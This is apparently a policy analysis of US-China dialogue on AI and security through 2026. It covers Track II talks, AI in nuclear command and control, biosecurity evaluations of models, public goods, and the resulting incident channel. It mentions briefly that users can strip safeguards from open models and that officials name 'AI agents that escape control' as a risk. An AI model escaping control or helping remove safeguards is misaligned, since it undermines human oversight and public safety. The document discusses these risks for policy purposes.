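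The dialogue on AI and international security between Brookings and CISS has the longest record to judge by. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. Its founders were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders and says the teams met regularly in neutral countries. The talks continued through a pandemic and changes of American president.

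Its most tangible product is a shared vocabulary. Each side has published project reports, and there are three reports on AI terminology. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) says that by April 2024 the teams had agreed on 25 terms but were still divided over autonomy and intelligence. Such definitions matter because a promise to restrict "autonomous" weapons covers a great many systems if the word includes those a human can still switch off, but very few otherwise. Official negotiators need them too. Before the September 2026 talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns.

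Participants claim other benefits that are harder to measure. Xiao writes that the exchanges reduce misunderstanding, and Sun writes that they build expert consensus that can eventually support official talks. Hass describes progress as "very jagged", with sudden advances after meetings that seem to achieve nothing. Lu and Cai write that unofficial contact survives political tension. Their example is academic cooperation among Harvard, Tsinghua and Microsoft Research during Trump's first term. It shows that researchers can keep working together, but it is weak evidence about talks on national security. The Brookings–Tsinghua series supports their claim better.

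Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who take part in the talks or work for the institutions that run them. Hass and Edelman do not trace any government decision to the dialogue, and the deniability they value would make such a link hard to prove. The unofficial teams had been meeting for more than four years by the time of the Geneva meeting in May 2024, yet by Hass's own account the officials arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The experts' talks had not given the two governments a common plan.

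Other formats produce firmer results on easier subjects. The digital economy dialogue of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, for example, ended in an agreed text. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that participants in talks on AI and security could spread knowledge with harmful uses, such as code for cyberattacks, or unintentionally reveal what their countries can do. Experts discussing the openly released model could safely work out which failures deserve a warning to the other country. They could not share every test result, and only their governments could require a company or an army to send the warning.

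## The topics Zhao considers realistic

In his Shanghai remarks of April 2026, Zhao briefly names three topics. He wants the governments to deepen "communication and coordination" on AI in nuclear command and control and on biosecurity, and he suggests that they jointly supply more AI-related public goods to developing countries. He does not describe what an agreement would contain or how either country could check it, so those details have to be worked out from other people's work and the nature of each subject.

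### AI in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems through which a state decides on, orders and prevents the use of nuclear weapons. A faulty system could lead either side to conclude wrongly that an attack has begun. Both countries would suffer whichever made the mistake, so even hostile governments have a reason to talk.

Biden and Xi had already addressed the most obvious part of the subject when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the sentence. It came without definitions, reporting duties or inspections.

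Before the decision, satellites and radars collect signals, warning staff judge whether these show an attack, intelligence officers estimate what the other side intends, and planners prepare options for the leader. A state could use AI at every stage and still keep the 2024 commitment. If a program misread an exercise as preparation for a launch, and a planning tool working from the same error ranked an early strike as the best option, a leader with ten minutes to choose would control the decision but have no independent information to base it on. People also had the authority throughout when American forces nearly boarded the merchant ship, but a false AI-assisted report had misled them.

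AI may also make these stages safer, for example by helping warning staff recognise a false alarm, so neither military is likely to accept a ban. An agreement could instead limit how far commanders rely on AI. The two governments could promise that no automated system can send a launch order, and that staff will confirm any AI-generated warning through sensors and analysis that use different software. They could also rule out AI-assisted cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems, and name officers whom the other side can ask about an unexplained alert.

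Such promises would be very hard to check. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a military can change its software as soon as they leave, and letting them read the code might show them how to attack it. Soon after Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, two researchers at Tsinghua University raised this problem in *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, which the Washington think tank CSIS translated (Wang and Zhu, 2024). They recall that an American declaration on responsible military AI originally included human control of nuclear launches. Washington removed this from the revised version, which 46 countries supported by November 2023. Wang and Zhu think it did so because strategic forces are sensitive, the technology is widespread and inspections are difficult.

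Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle within a year of that article, so the promise was possible. But they did not attempt the inspections, and the Tsinghua researchers' doubts about arms control still stand. James Andrew Lewis, an American who has taken part in negotiations with China, has similar doubts. Asked in October 2026 whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, he answered, "The short answer is no." According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Lewis pointed out that the two countries see the risks differently and that negotiators lack the data they would need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

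Zhao's wording fits this limited approach, since officials can communicate and coordinate without accepting a verified limit. Officers from both sides could brief each other on doctrine or work through a hypothetical false alarm. They would learn how the other side's commanders are supposed to treat a machine's warning, but they would not learn how the machine itself behaves.

Political disputes can interrupt talks even on these topics. Beijing suspended its nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later it still affirmed the principle of human control, perhaps because a single sentence required little of it and no further meetings.

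### Biosecurity

Zhao's proposal is about AI, so "biosecurity" most likely refers to the danger that someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, though the term could also include natural epidemics and laboratory accidents. The two countries' common interest is unusually clear here, because an epidemic that a small group started in any country could soon reach both.

Cooperation is nevertheless awkward, because experts need dangerous knowledge to test how dangerous a model is. To find out whether a model gives real help, testers ask it questions and compare its answers with correct ones. These questions and answers would be valuable to the people the testers want to stop. Results are sensitive too, because if a government reported that one public model did much better than the rest, a criminal would know which model to use. The other government could also infer from the choice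 of questions what its rival fears and perhaps where the rival's defences are weak.

The two governments could avoid much of this by exchanging methods and conclusions without sharing the questions. Each could say what level of help it considers unacceptable and whether a given model passed, and warn the other when a released model turned out to be dangerous. They could also require companies that make custom genetic material to screen their customers and orders. This would help even after a criminal had obtained an unsafe model, because the criminal would still need the material.

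Each country could check some of this without the other's help, but American experts could check more. They can download the leading Chinese models and test them freely, while Chinese experts cannot download the closed American ones. Neither side can examine models that the other's companies or armed forces keep private.

The same difference makes an agreement harder to reach. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and cut off a user. Once a company has published an open model, it can do neither, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Strict common rules would therefore be hardest on China's open-source developers, and Beijing could easily see the rules as another attempt to hold back its industry. The two governments also distrust each other about biology. The White House website has a page titled *Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19*,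 which makes it harder to start a conversation about openness in Chinese laboratories.

### Global public goods

Global public goods are goods open to all countries. In AI they might include shared models, training, safety tools or computing access. Some are much easier to share than others. Any number of countries can use a published safety test at once, but only one can use a given hour of computing time, so somebody has to decide which country gets it.

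Both governments have an interest in developing countries using AI safely. Criminals can attack Chinese or American networks through badly protected systems in a third country, and officials there have to recognise an AI incident before they can warn anyone. A joint programme could train these officials, translate safety tests into languages that commercial developers neglect, and publish a common guide to evaluating models. Delivery would be fairly easy to check, because the recipients would know whether the courses took place and the promised computing time arrived.

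The main obstacle is that China and the United States are competing for the same users, as Zhao describes in the same remarks. Washington is promoting a "full-stack" AI ecosystem, from chips to applications, among its allies, while China is encouraging open-source models and has set up data centres suited to AI in East Africa and Southeast Asia. A ministry that builds its services on one country's technology will probably keep using it, so even a free offer can bring the giver business and influence. Zhao's own advice is mixed. In April he suggested providing public goods together with the United States, but in his December column he recommended narrowing the digital divide as part of Beijing's response to an American initiative.

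Competition may supply some of these goods without any agreement. China Daily reports that Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics expects competition to give more of the gains from AI to users instead of developers. The same article cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmarks by about 15 per cent early in 2026 and about 3 per cent by October. Countries that can choose between two nearly equal suppliers have less need for a joint model. They would gain more from joint work that neither supplier has a commercial reason to do, such as safety tests in languages with few speakers.

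Shared computing centres would be a difficult place to start. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A centre with Chinese and American partners might well conflict with those rules.

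### Two other lists

Wang and Zhu published their list in January 2024, more than two years before Zhao's remarks. They expected more agreement on "non-traditional" security, which includes crime, terrorism and social problems, than on military affairs. Bessent's aim in May 2026 was narrower. He wanted to keep powerful models from non-state actors.

| Subject | Zhao, April 2026 | Wang and Zhu, January 2024 | Bessent, May 2026 |
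|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Nuclear command and control | Voluntary openness about each side's positions; crisis communication | Not mentioned |
| Criminals and terrorists | Biosecurity, if Zhao means deliberate misuse | Joint action against crime and terrorism | Keeping powerful models from non-state actors |
| Governance and development | Public goods for developing countries | Shared principles; exchange of domestic experience; ways to identify AI-generated video and text | Not mentioned |
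| Trade | Not mentioned | Avoiding the misuse of export controls | Not mentioned |

Zhao gives nuclear questions more prominence than the Tsinghua researchers Wang and Zhu, who thought the leading AI powers were unlikely to agree soon on arms control for AI in strategic decisions. They saw more promise in principles that both countries already say they support, such as human control over machines and opposition to discrimination, and asked whether officials could turn these into a common text. Such a text would be fairly easy to negotiate but might change very little. Their list of supposedly easier topics also includes a much harder one, a Chinese request that Washington not misuse export controls. That request would reopen a dispute that had divided the two governments since before the Geneva talks.

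Bessent's aim overlaps with Zhao's interest in biosecurity, since a terrorist seeking a biological weapon is a non-state actor. But Bessent's aim leaves out what the two states do themselves, including their use of AI in nuclear command. This makes it easier for both governments to accept, because neither has to discuss its own armed forces.

### The September talks and what followed

Officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the exchange, according to CCTV News. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains only one sentence about the exchange and no details.

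Bessent gave more detail in a CNBC interview. According to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal*, he said the two sides had agreed to establish a formal dialogue, with an emergency line for AI safety incidents. He wanted to begin discussing protocols for the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control and non-state actors, particularly in cyberspace.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the eight results. The two countries agreed to establish an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", to hold the next exchange in November, and to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The AI item does not include nuclear command and control, biosecurity or public goods. Nuclear weapons appear elsewhere in the list, but only in connection with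 Iran.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the American and Chinese texts side by side. They are almost the same, except that the American text calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not limit the talks to machines more capable than people. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Both texts include "benefits" as well as "risks", which gives Beijing room to raise development aid and joint research.

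Reports differ on whether this dialogue had already begun. China's commerce ministry described the New York exchange as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, while Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) dates the first talks to November. Both governments call the November meeting the "next exchange" in their texts, so they appear to have counted the one in New York.

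Wu (2026), in the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, writes that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts considered the steps important because working groups could keep problems from growing. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. It is separate from the AI dialogue but may matter more to Zhao's nuclear topic, because finance officials lead the AI talks, and an officer who wanted to ask about a suspicious missile alert would need to reach the other country's military.

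Biosecurity came up only as a possible later topic. Bessent suggested that future discussions could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, Anadolu Agency reported. On 10 November he described a more immediate agenda to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing models could help with biosecurity, but he did not present it as a biosecurity measure.

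Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (quoted in AsiaOne). This is the closest the renewed talks have come to Zhao's nuclear topic. A nuclear strike would be a major military operation, so the understanding should cover the decision to launch one. It covers more than the Lima statement but commits the two governments to less, because a person who merely approves a machine's recommendation is "involved" without having much control. Bessent did not mention nuclear warning or intelligence. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

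By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of a separate November session of the AI dialogue. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. In his November speech, he said the presidents' meeting there would advance the dialogue. The officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may have treated the summit as the promised exchange.

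The announced results have not included public goods for developing countries. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun came nearest to the subject on 28 September, when he called the dialogue a pathway towards "AI for good and for all" and said that the United Nations should be the main channel for global governance (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)), but he did not propose a joint programme. The American position makes such a programme less likely, at least through the United Nations. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. A training programme or a set of translated safety tests would not require global regulation, so the two countries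 could still provide them despite that disagreement.
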